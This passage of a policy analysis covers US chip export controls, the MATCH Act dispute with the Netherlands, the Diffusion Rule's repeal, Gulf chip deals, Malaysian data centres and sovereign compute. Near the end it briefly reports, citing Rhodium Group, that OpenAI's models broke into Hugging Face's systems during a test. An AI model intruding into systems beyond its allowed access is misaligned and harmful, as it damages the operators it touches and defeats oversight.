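4. **Compulsion:** Commerce claims jurisdiction over machines from the countries it has named. It can reach any machine that contains American parts or a chip made with American technology. It can also restrict essential American components, such as light sources.
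5. **Release:** Commerce may lift these controls once an ally adopts equivalent ones, but has 60 days to restore them if the ally later weakens its rules.

Listing whole companies addresses another weakness in the current rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that lawmakers fear Chinese companies buy machines for older factories and later move them to advanced ones.

The bill has several versions. The House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gave allies more time and relaxed the terms for servicing. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version with the longer deadline by 36 votes to 8. The Senate kept the shorter deadline but added conditions. According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), the Commerce Department would act only if diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially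 harm national security.

| | House bill as introduced | House substitute | Senate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | SMIC, Huawei and the large memory makers |
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Servicing machines in listed factories | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required | Licence required, with a policy of refusal |

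The House substitute doesn't name Huawei, but this matters less than it seems because its list would still include any Chinese-owned factory making advanced chips. The sponsors also dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching machines, which carve deep holes into very cold wafers, but kept the ban on DUV immersion machines in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

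In December 2026, congressional leaders cleared a revised measure for the pending defence bill. Eastland reports that it would require companies such as ASML to get US permission to service restricted machines, whereas an earlier version banned them from doing so. The negotiators had not yet released the text. The White House had reportedly asked them to exempt equipment for making older kinds of chips.

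At first, a permission requirement is much weaker than a ban, because BIS could approve every application. But BIS could later stop the work without a new law, which would leave Chinese factories unsure whether they could keep their machines running. Washington could use that uncertainty in bargaining with Beijing and The Hague.

The deadlines look short compared with how long Japan and the Netherlands took to follow the US rules of October 2022. Japan's rules took effect 289 days later and the Dutch rules 329 days later, both in 2023. Including all extensions, the Senate version allows 240 days and the House substitute allows 300. Japan would have met only the House deadline, and the Netherlands would have missed both, even though it had agreed to act.

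### The Dutch and German objections

The Dutch government's main objection to the US MATCH Act, a bill to curb ASML's exports, is that it should decide what Dutch companies export. It told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went much too far (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Parliament backed ASML in the same debate (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act*).

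The Dutch accept that some sales are dangerous. They already require licences for ASML's better DUV machines and want to keep judging applications case by case. In June 2026 Sjoerdsma signed the declaration joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, while lobbying in Washington against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The dispute is therefore about who sets the controls as well as how far they should go.

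Germany also has a stake, because the German company Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines. According to IO+, Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, and Bart Groothuis, a Dutch one, argue that the United States could erode European trust by enforcing controls selectively, letting Nvidia sell AI chips to China while trying to stop ASML from selling machines there. A Dutch minister who asks ASML to give up sales has to explain why Nvidia doesn't have to do the same.

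European governments also see Russia as a greater military threat than China. NATO's 2022 strategy calls Russia the most significant and direct threat to its members, and China's armed forces are much farther from Europe. Slowing Chinese AI therefore does less for Dutch or German security than for American or Japanese security. But the Russian threat also makes Europe depend on American weapons and protection, which gives its governments a reason to avoid a serious break with Washington.

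The Netherlands also has money at stake in ASML's sales to China. Zhang puts China's share of ASML's 2025 sales at 29.1 percent, while IO+ puts it at 33 percent of €32.7 billion. The IO+ figure may be higher because it covers only machines, and service makes up a smaller part of ASML's business in China than elsewhere. ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. The revenue loss would be about €4.7 billion on 2025 sales, several times the $1 billion to $1.5 billion usually cited as ASML's service revenue in China. Dassen's estimate makes sense if it includes lost machine sales, because few factories would buy a machine that nobody is allowed to repair. The agreed version would cost ASML less as long as BIS granted permission.

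Dassen also argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. The Hindustan Times adds that the restrictions would hurt industries that have little to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and could not expand that production without more DUV machines.

The other EU governments have taken the Dutch side. After a meeting of trade ministers, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should coordinate controls and not impose them on each other, according to *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*, from Lithuania's tv3.lt. France's trade minister said the EU would respond if companies such as ASML suffered. But the EU does not want an escalation, and neither Šefčovič nor Sjoerdsma would say what the response might be. Sjoerdsma had little hope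 of stopping the bill, the Dutch regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant reports in *EU steunt Nederland in strijd tegen Amerikaanse 'Anti-ASML-wet'*.

### The American reply

Supporters of the bill answer that ASML will lose its Chinese business anyway. John Moolenaar, a sponsor, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. On this view, partial controls are the worst policy for ASML too, because they give China time and tools to replace it.

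China's purchases support part of this argument. Amuse on X, citing an investigation by Moolenaar's committee, reports that the five leading toolmakers' sales to Chinese state-owned companies rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, and that CXMT's expansion could ease Huawei's memory shortage.

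*Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), by the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, argues for giving allies a deadline and extending American jurisdiction if they miss it. The group has elsewhere called DUV lithography the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain.

Moolenaar is probably right about where Chinese policy leads, since Beijing wants all-Chinese equipment. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. But ASML can earn a great deal before China replaces it, and it spends some of that money on the research that keeps it ahead. Washington gains most from an earlier ban if AI becomes decisive before the Chinese machines are ready.

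The complaint about unfair competition is weaker. American toolmakers have lost some customers to their Dutch and Japanese rivals, but Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA still earned $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan has stronger security reasons than the Netherlands to slow China down. It lies close to Taiwan, hosts large American forces and has a territorial dispute with Beijing. It has also said less in public about the MATCH Act. But Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does, and the same ban would cover Nikon's DUV machines.

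China is already punishing Japan over Taiwan. After Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke in 2025 about a possible conflict there, China restricted exports to Japan of goods with civilian and military uses. In June 2026 it barred such exports to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 more on a watch list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). In September it required Chinese importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used in chipmaking, to pay deposits of up to 99.2 percent (Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures*).

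These measures could lead Japan either to tighten its controls or to hold back. Japan has less to lose by tightening them now that China is already punishing it, but Japanese companies may want their government to avoid another dispute with China. If Japan adopted the American rules and the Netherlands did not, the United States could single out the Dutch as the only holdout.

South Korea matters more for memory chips than for lithography. Samsung and SK Hynix run large factories in China that need foreign equipment. Both House versions of the bill exempt existing factories in China that remain under foreign ownership, so these plants could keep buying machines. Without that exemption, South Korea would have had a strong reason to join the Dutch in opposing the bill.

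Washington also has direct power over the Korean companies. In 2025 BIS withdrew their standing permission to bring American equipment into their Chinese factories and moved them to yearly approvals. South Korea therefore goes along partly because Washington can decline to renew those approvals.

### How China could retaliate

China dominates the refining of rare earths, the metals in the strong magnets that cars, weapons and precision machinery need. In 2025 it used this dominance to win a concession from Washington, suspending new rare earth controls for a year when the Trump administration suspended its rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries. Smaller US allies are unlikely to resist such pressure better than the United States did.

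The Netherlands has already faced Chinese retaliation. In September 2025 its government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of simple chips. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The chips were cheap, but they were hard to replace quickly and important to Germany's car industry, and carmakers soon warned of shortages. The Dutch government gave way within weeks, suspending its order in November.

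Beijing can also punish companies directly. IO+ reports that in 2026 China adopted decrees with heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If Washington refused ASML permission to service a machine in Shanghai, ASML might have to break either American or Chinese law. Chinese courts can reach its staff and offices in China and the money customers there owe it. American penalties would be worse, because ASML needs American parts and sells to American chipmakers. It would therefore probably obey Washington and accept the losses in China.

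Beijing has a reason to be careful, because cutting off supplies to the whole of Europe would help Washington persuade Europeans that depending on China is dangerous. So far it has condemned the bill as "technological terrorism" while receiving the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, who said in Beijing on 25 November that his government aimed to keep the bill from passing. Punishing the Dutch while they are fighting the bill would work against China's interests.

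### What happened to CoCom

The western allies ran a similar system against the Soviet bloc for more than four decades through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, founded in 1949. It eventually had 17 members, made up of the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members had no treaty, but they agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods and enforced them under their own laws. A member that wanted to export a listed item as an exception needed the consent of all the others, so the United States and any of its allies could veto each other's sales of these goods.

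The allies cooperated less when they disagreed about the threat. From 1952 they restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. Britain, which wanted the Chinese market, dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, and most of the others followed. Congress had tried to force cooperation with the Battle Act of 1951, which required the president to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Presidents used the law's exceptions and never cut off a country's aid. The MATCH Act could also go unenforced. According to Amuse on X, the Dutch government plans to ask the administration not to enforce the Act if Congress passes it.

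The 1982 dispute over the Siberian gas pipeline was the clearest test of American jurisdiction over allied companies. Western European countries had agreed to buy the gas, and their companies had contracts to supply equipment for the pipeline. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American technology under licence.

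France and Britain ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and West Germany and Italy also supported deliveries. Even Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally, opposed the ban. Washington barred several European companies from buying American goods, but the equipment still went to the Soviet Union. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, after five months, in return for little more than joint studies of trade with the Soviet bloc. The pipeline opened about a year later.

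American pressure worked much better in the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls. The sales broke CoCom's rules, and the companies deceived their governments about the exports.

When the case became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, raised the penalties for illegal exports and hired more inspectors. Norway also tightened its controls. Congress still imposed sanctions on the companies in 1988.

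In the Toshiba case, the United States was enforcing a rule that Japan and Norway had already accepted, whereas in the pipeline dispute it was imposing a new rule on governments that thought the trade was in their interest. The MATCH Act would also impose a new rule, because the Dutch have never agreed to stop all sales of DUV immersion machines or to stop servicing them.

But Washington has more practical power now than in 1982. France's Alsthom could make the turbine rotors that General Electric was no longer allowed to supply, whereas ASML would need years to remove American technology from its machines. The European companies had only a few pipeline contracts at stake, while ASML's future depends on customers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which rely on American tools.

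CoCom lasted because its members faced a common enemy, whose army was in the middle of Europe, and relied on the United States for their defence. They also lost fairly little trade by complying, since the Soviet bloc bought only a few percent of western exports. As the Soviet threat faded, the members shortened the lists of controlled goods from 1990 and closed CoCom in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and none can veto another's sales. The chip controls have had to rely on agreements among a few countries partly because Russia could block any new Wassenaar list.

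### Whether compulsion lengthens consent

An ally has reason to go along while

security gained + cost of defying Washington > lost sales + cost of Chinese retaliation

The Netherlands gains only modest security from the controls, and Chinese retaliation would hurt it badly. Lost sales matter less than they did, because China's share of ASML's business has halved since 2024 as other customers have bought more. The MATCH Act adds pressure to comply by attaching severe consequences to refusal. Japan gains more security, and the US may not need to compel it if Tokyo concludes that China will punish it whether or not it goes along.

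The threat of the Act has not persuaded the Dutch. In April their foreign ministry declined to comment on a draft law. In June ministers lobbied in Washington for the second time in a short period, and the trade minister seemed irritated (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). By late November the government was publicly campaigning against the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten intends to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

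Amuse on X argues that a fixed deadline weakens the president's hand. If Jetten offered to immediately stop servicing the best machines at a few advanced factories and to share intelligence, in return for continued sales to older factories, a president might prefer that to a complete ban that arrives later. The Act would allow the deal only if it had the same practical effect as the American rules. The objection is reasonable, but Washington had almost four years to seek such a deal without a deadline, and China more than doubled its stock of DUV machines in that time.

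Once the Act is law, the Dutch government will probably adopt enough of the American rules to keep control of licensing, as it did in 2024. ASML cannot do without American parts, and the EU has avoided saying how it would respond. The change on servicing makes this more likely, because the government could require licences for repairs without shutting down ASML's Chinese business. Compelling the allies would then keep them complying for several more years.

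It would also make allies comply less willingly. Controls work best when allied officials look for diversion themselves, warn Washington about new purchases and agree to update the rules. A government that feels coerced can meet its formal obligations and do none of this. Its companies also have an incentive to replace American parts. When Washington tightened controls on satellite components in 1999, a French manufacturer developed a satellite without American parts and sold it to China. ASML would find this much harder, but each part it replaced would weaken the American claim to jurisdiction over its machines.

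Both House versions of the Act expire after five years, which would be around the end of 2031 if it becomes law this winter. By then China may be close to meeting its own demand for AI chips, so compulsion will probably keep the allies complying while the controls on machines matter most, provided BIS grants enough servicing licences that they lose less by cooperating than by resisting. If BIS refuses nearly all of those licences while American chips go on sale in China, the Dutch would have the motive and the European support to resist, as France and Britain did in 1982.

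## How long countries that buy and host AI chips will accept US conditions

The Netherlands can bargain with Washington because American chipmakers need its lithography machines. Countries that only buy AI chips, or host other people's data centres that use them, lack that leverage. They can accept American conditions, look for another supplier or do without the chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

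The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy as many AI chips as they liked. China, Russia and other adversaries could buy none. The remaining countries, more than 120 by the count of De La Feld (2025), formed a middle group with limits. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets these out:

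| Buyer in a middle-group country | Limit |
|---|---|
| Anyone placing a small order | About 1,700 advanced chips, not counted towards the country's cap |
| Other buyers without special status | 50,000 chips for the whole country, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington |
| A local company that met US security standards | 320,000 chips over two years |
| A company from the US or a close ally that met the standards | 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country |

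The caps were meant to make it harder to pass chips on to China and to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and a few allied countries. A middle-group country therefore faced a limit even if none of its chips reached China. The limit was tight for a country with large plans. Data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added 700,000 H100-equivalents in ten months of 2026, seven times the two countries' basic caps combined.

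Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group. In response, the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Poland's deputy prime minister called his country's exclusion "incomprehensible". *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a CNAS report, states that Israel convened an emergency panel and India said it would raise the matter with Washington. Egan thinks the insult of being left out of the top group did as much damage as the caps, because some of the countries that objected had no plans to buy enough chips to reach them.

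The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) repeats the allies' complaint, saying the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them.

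But BIS left the Diffusion Rule in its regulations for another 18 months without replacing it. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may have used the gap to acquire Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance saying that such sales had needed licences since 2023. Governments and data centre operators had to guess which rules applied until BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026.

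### Deals in place of caps

Persian Gulf countries gained most from the change. In May 2025 the administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import Nvidia's most advanced chips, reportedly 500,000 a year until 2027 and possibly until 2030. Each year's allowance is ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap. If all the chips were B300s, they would provide about 1.25 million H100-equivalents a year, more than Huawei's entire output in 2026.

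A fifth of the chips would go to G42, the leading Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the Emirates. For each data centre G42 builds in the Emirates, it has to build an equivalent one in the United States. Separate company deals with Saudi Arabia cover more than $80 billion of AI investment.

In July 2026 Washington went further and let the Emirati government and certain companies receive AI chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) says one reason for improving the country's status was its support for Epic Fury, an American military operation. The November rule then required licences for other shipments to the Emirates. As Holland & Knight explain, a transaction is exempt only if every party is a preapproved company or agency, so access now depends on a list that Washington can change.

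Egan supports the Gulf deals but doubts that the Emirates have chosen a side. G42 agreed to give up its Chinese holdings to win American chips, but it reportedly transferred them to a fund controlled by its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is also the Emirates' national security adviser. Egan asks what the Emirates would do if they ever had enough computing power to manage without American partners.

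Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of US companies offer other countries packages of chips, cloud services and models, with diplomatic and financial support from the US government. Rhodium Group reports that Washington has also made some trade deals conditional on the other country aligning with US export controls. This condition implicitly rules out Huawei's AI chips, which Washington says break its rules because they contain American technology.

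In an August 2025 deal with the US, the EU agreed to buy $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security standards that would stop technology reaching "destinations of concern" (Bermingham 2025, *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*). The deal also set US tariffs on most European exports at 15 percent. The Brussels think tank CERRE, in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), expects such commitments to keep shaping European AI policy unless the EU's members act together more. A government that accepted the chip conditions to avoid higher tariffs has less reason to keep to them if the tariffs rise anyway.

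Pax Silica, the American-led group that the Netherlands joined in June 2026, covers the whole supply chain from minerals to data centres. The EU has also signed its declaration. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* presents signing as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty" and also mentions the Chips Act 2.0, a plan to strengthen European chip supply. The EU is therefore cooperating with the US while trying to depend on it less. Membership does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore signed at the launch in December 2025, and eleven months later the US put it on the list of countries that need licences.

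### The five-country licence requirement

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to ship AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Department can add countries after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Norway and South Africa were on an earlier version of the list, according to one account in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

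BIS judges each application separately. It considers how well the destination country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with American officials, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. A government can therefore help its companies get chips by enforcing its controls well. Washington could also impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA.

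| | AI Diffusion Rule | Rules since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries affected, apart from adversaries | More than 120 | Five named countries, the UAE and some that already needed licences |
| Number of chips | Caps for countries and companies | No fixed cap; BIS decides each case |
| American cloud companies | Up to 7 percent of their capacity in any one country | Exempt in the five countries if they report shipments |
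| How a country gets better terms | An agreement that doubles its cap | A bilateral deal or stricter enforcement at home |

Most countries are better off under the new rules, but the ones on the list cannot plan as easily. Under a cap of 50,000 chips, a government at least knew what to expect.

The exemption for American companies also affects who owns the chips. An adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* expects the rule to hurt telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want their own chips more than those that rent from an American cloud provider. The easiest way for a Thai university to comply is therefore to rely on Amazon or Microsoft for computing.

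Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has offered to arrange American inspections, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He said his country does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against companies that use Singapore to evade them. Singapore accounts for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported chip revenue but uses only 1 percent of the chips, because most go straight to other countries. Wong thought Singapore could cope with losing some of that trade and cared more about the chips its own companies use.

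The US has not always cooperated in return. Singapore's authorities say American officials gave them little information or help when they investigated Megaspeed in 2025. Megaspeed is the cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China.

### Malaysia's bet on data centres

Malaysia has more at stake than any other host. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved about $30 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing, 35 percent of all the investment it approved. As of November, 55 of the 117 approved data centre projects were running.

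Johor has about 60 percent of Malaysia's data centres, and developers built much of that capacity for Chinese tenants. *Sudden chill amid a boom* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites industry and government sources who say ByteDance leases about 90 percent of Johor's computing capacity. *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, also in The Straits Times, reports industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. The two figures are compatible if Johor also has about 60 percent of national capacity, since 90 percent of that would be 54 percent of the national total.

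Not all of this capacity is AI chips. A person familiar with DayOne says that TikTok accounts for less than 40 percent of the capacity its customers have booked and uses ordinary processors there. ChinaTalk found that what appears to be a ByteDance company provides 69 percent of DayOne's revenue, which suggests heavier dependence. Both figures could be right if newer customers are mostly from elsewhere, because bookings include data centres not yet built, while revenue comes from those already in use. DayOne also has a reason to play down its Chinese business, since it had been planning to sell shares to the public.

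The new rule immediately disrupted investment and lending. A day after it took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai developer, cancelled a $49 million land purchase it had announced four days earlier, and lost its deposit. Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia chips, a person familiar with the matter told Mint. DayOne put its share sale on hold, and AirTrunk, another operator, postponed raising $1.5 billion. A Kuala Lumpur banker told The Straits Times that his bank had paused new loans to the industry and expected to wait three to six months for clarity.

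Within two days of the announcement, Malaysia's government chose to comply. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, told operators not to operate in Malaysia if they were unwilling to follow American rules. His reason, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, was that anyone who wants an American chip has to accept the conditions that come with it. When Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November, Malaysia prepared to tell its data centres not to host them, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

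Malaysia's ability to enforce the rules is less clear. It does not require a licence to import AI chips, and it has never required data centres to disclose their users. Johari admitted in November that his ministry had no details of their Chinese customers. He plans to make operators disclose their electricity use and how many chips they import, but only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

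The government expects to put a broader data centre law before parliament in 2027, while operators with large Chinese customers need American licences by mid-February. Even operators willing to cooperate may not know who ultimately uses the servers they house, because many rent out space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own machines.

### American tenants for Chinese ones

James Chai, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Mint, thinks Malaysia's operators now need new customers and that only American companies are likely to want as much computing power as the Chinese did. American cloud companies struggle to find sites and electricity at home, so chips already installed in Johor could appeal to them.

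Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major customers include ByteDance, shows how much an operator may have to change. It had about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of 2026. It signed up a San Francisco AI company in September and wants at least 70 percent of its customers to be American by mid-2027.

The switch will cost operators money. People in the industry told Mint that operators may have to cut prices to attract new tenants. Some have contracts with Chinese tenants that let them stop service if US rules change. Others may have to break their agreements early. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, gives five to seven years as the usual length of such agreements.

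A Shanghai-based former project manager told The Straits Times that up to half of the future data-centre capacity already signed for in South-East Asia might never be built. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to stay strong because Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the main clients of the builders they follow (The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026)). These forecasts cover different groups of projects, so builders with American clients may have a good year even if operators with Chinese clients go bankrupt.

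If half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, that business amounts to about 0.7 gigawatts, far less than the 12.3 gigawatts of planned data centres that Kenanga counts as having already secured electricity. Defying Washington to keep the existing Chinese tenants would put the chip supply for all of those projects at risk. The data centres already running would last for a few years, but they would lose customers as newer chips became available elsewhere. Malaysia would also risk its relations with its largest foreign investor. American companies accounted for about $14 billion of the investment approved in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about $9 billion from China.

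The United States also benefits from Malaysia's cooperation. American export-control officers usually arrange visits with the data centres, but local governments generally help, and Malaysian customs records are the best way to tell whether chips have left the country. If Malaysia stopped cooperating, the United States could block further shipments but would find it harder to trace the chips already there.

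Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, wants South-East Asian countries to negotiate with Washington together. They would have more bargaining power as a group, because American cloud companies have put more than $21 billion into AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand alone. But the countries also compete with each other for data centres. A country that got an exemption like the Emirates' could win projects from the others, so each has a reason to make its own deal.

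### Huawei's chips abroad

In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026 for a national AI system. Her office withdrew the statement a day later. Huawei also reportedly offered small numbers of the chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but Rhodium Group reports that these offers failed because the potential buyers feared an American reaction.

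Huawei has approached the Egyptian market through cloud services. It opened a group of data centres in Cairo in 2024, which gives it customers and staff there before it has many AI chips to offer.

Huawei's export record is poor partly because of American pressure and partly because the company cannot fill even its Chinese orders. Replacing just the computing power that Johor and Batam added between January and October 2026 would take about 1.4 million Ascend 950s, equal to four-fifths of the computing power Huawei makes in a year.

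A commercial data centre would have other reasons to hesitate over Huawei's chips, which give much less computing power for the money than Nvidia's and need more electricity. Rhodium's figure is 2.5 times as much electricity for the same work. At that rate, Malaysia's planned 12.3 gigawatts, running Huawei chips, would do the work of about 5 gigawatts of American hardware. Many of the countries Huawei would like to sell to lack China's spare electricity.

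Huawei could more easily supply small government projects, since three thousand Ascends are 0.2 percent of its 2026 production. A ministry that wants a system Washington cannot restrict may not mind the price. Beijing might approve these exports even while Chinese companies are short of chips. It has already kept hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips from those companies to pursue a long-term goal, so it could ask them to give up a few thousand Ascends for influence abroad.

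Tan warns that strict US conditions could push foreign data centres towards Chinese suppliers, and that South-East Asian countries might then drop US technical standards too. Few Chinese chips are available, so such a shift can hardly happen on a large scale yet. Rhodium expects US pressure on individual buyers to become less effective once China can supply chips in large numbers.

### Chips from Europe, Japan, South Korea and India

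Several other countries are trying to make or design chips of their own:

| Company | Country | Product | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiPearl | France | General-purpose processors for supercomputers | TSMC |
| Rebellions | South Korea | Chips for running AI models | Samsung |
| FuriosaAI | South Korea | Chips for running AI models | TSMC |
| Rapidus | Japan | Advanced chips for other designers, planned from 2027 | Rapidus |
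| Tata Electronics | India | Older kinds of chips, at 28 nanometres and above | Tata, with Taiwan's Powerchip |

None of these companies offers a substitute for Nvidia's best chips. SiPearl's Rhea1 works alongside AI chips rather than replacing them. JUPITER, the European supercomputer in Germany that Rhea1 is intended for, gets most of its computing power from about 24,000 Nvidia chips. FuriosaAI's RNGD chip is a better example of what a small company can do. It has about a quarter of an H100's computing power and uses about a quarter of the electricity, which is efficient enough for companies that want to run models in an ordinary server room. But matching 50,000 H100s would take nearly 200,000 RNGD chips.

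A country that designs its own chips is still subject to American control if someone else has to make them. FuriosaAI designs its chip in Seoul, but TSMC makes it with American machines, so the chip falls under US law through the foreign direct product rule.

BIS tightened this hold in January 2025, in the same week as the Diffusion Rule. It told foundries to presume that any advanced processor they make for a customer is a restricted AI chip, unless they can show otherwise. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule lets foundries rebut this presumption only for approved or "authorized" designers.

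French, Japanese and Korean chip designers can qualify as authorized. An Emirati start-up could now qualify too, because the Emirates joined one of the eligible country groups in July 2026. An Israeli start-up could not, although Israel is a close American ally with a large chip industry. Washington could also change the list. A designer that lost its status would need a licence before TSMC could deliver its chips, even if it had designed them itself.

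Rapidus is trying to solve the manufacturing problem. Eight large Japanese companies founded it in 2022, and the government has provided most of its money. But it licensed its production process from IBM, buys its EUV machines from ASML and uses American equipment for other steps. Even if it succeeds, its chips will fall under American jurisdiction, like TSMC's. The factory would give Japan a second source of chips in case of a war over Taiwan, which is a good reason to build it, but Japan would still have to follow US export rules.

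India is further behind in manufacturing. Its first large chip factory, which Tata is building in Gujarat, will make chips for cars and household goods. By Rhodium's count, companies have announced nearly 20 gigawatts of AI data centres in India since 2025, and these will need foreign chips.

### The case for national computing capacity

Supporters of national computing capacity, often called sovereign compute, know they will be buying American chips for years, but they want to prevent anyone abroad from switching off the systems their hospitals, banks and armed forces use. The European Commission says in its plan for AI that "excessive dependence on non-EU infrastructure" may bring economic security risks. Through its InvestAI programme, it aims to raise about $230 billion of investment, part of it for very large data centres. The Dutch parliament has called for a national cloud service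 under Dutch control.

They got their best evidence in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on national security grounds. European users lost access along with everyone else. Virkkunen responded that Europe was an opportunity and not a security risk, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). She had used almost the same words about the Diffusion Rule 17 months earlier. The Commission added that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners.

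A country with its own data centre could have kept working with an open model, which its developer cannot withdraw once people have downloaded it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, relied on one when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test. It first asked commercial AI services for help, but their safety rules blocked the request, so it ran a Chinese open model on its own machines to contain the attack, according to Rhodium Group.

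Owning chips also gives a country time if the US cuts off supply. Washington can block sales of new chips but has no practical way to disable those already in a government's own building. A country that normally replaces a fifth of its chips each year would still have 60 percent of them two years after supplies stopped, which is enough to keep public services running.

The country's stock of chips is not enough to develop leading models. At their recent rate of growth, the largest training runs would become nearly 18 times as large over the same two years, while the country's stock shrank. Sovereign compute works much better as insurance against losing access than as a way to compete with American or Chinese AI companies.

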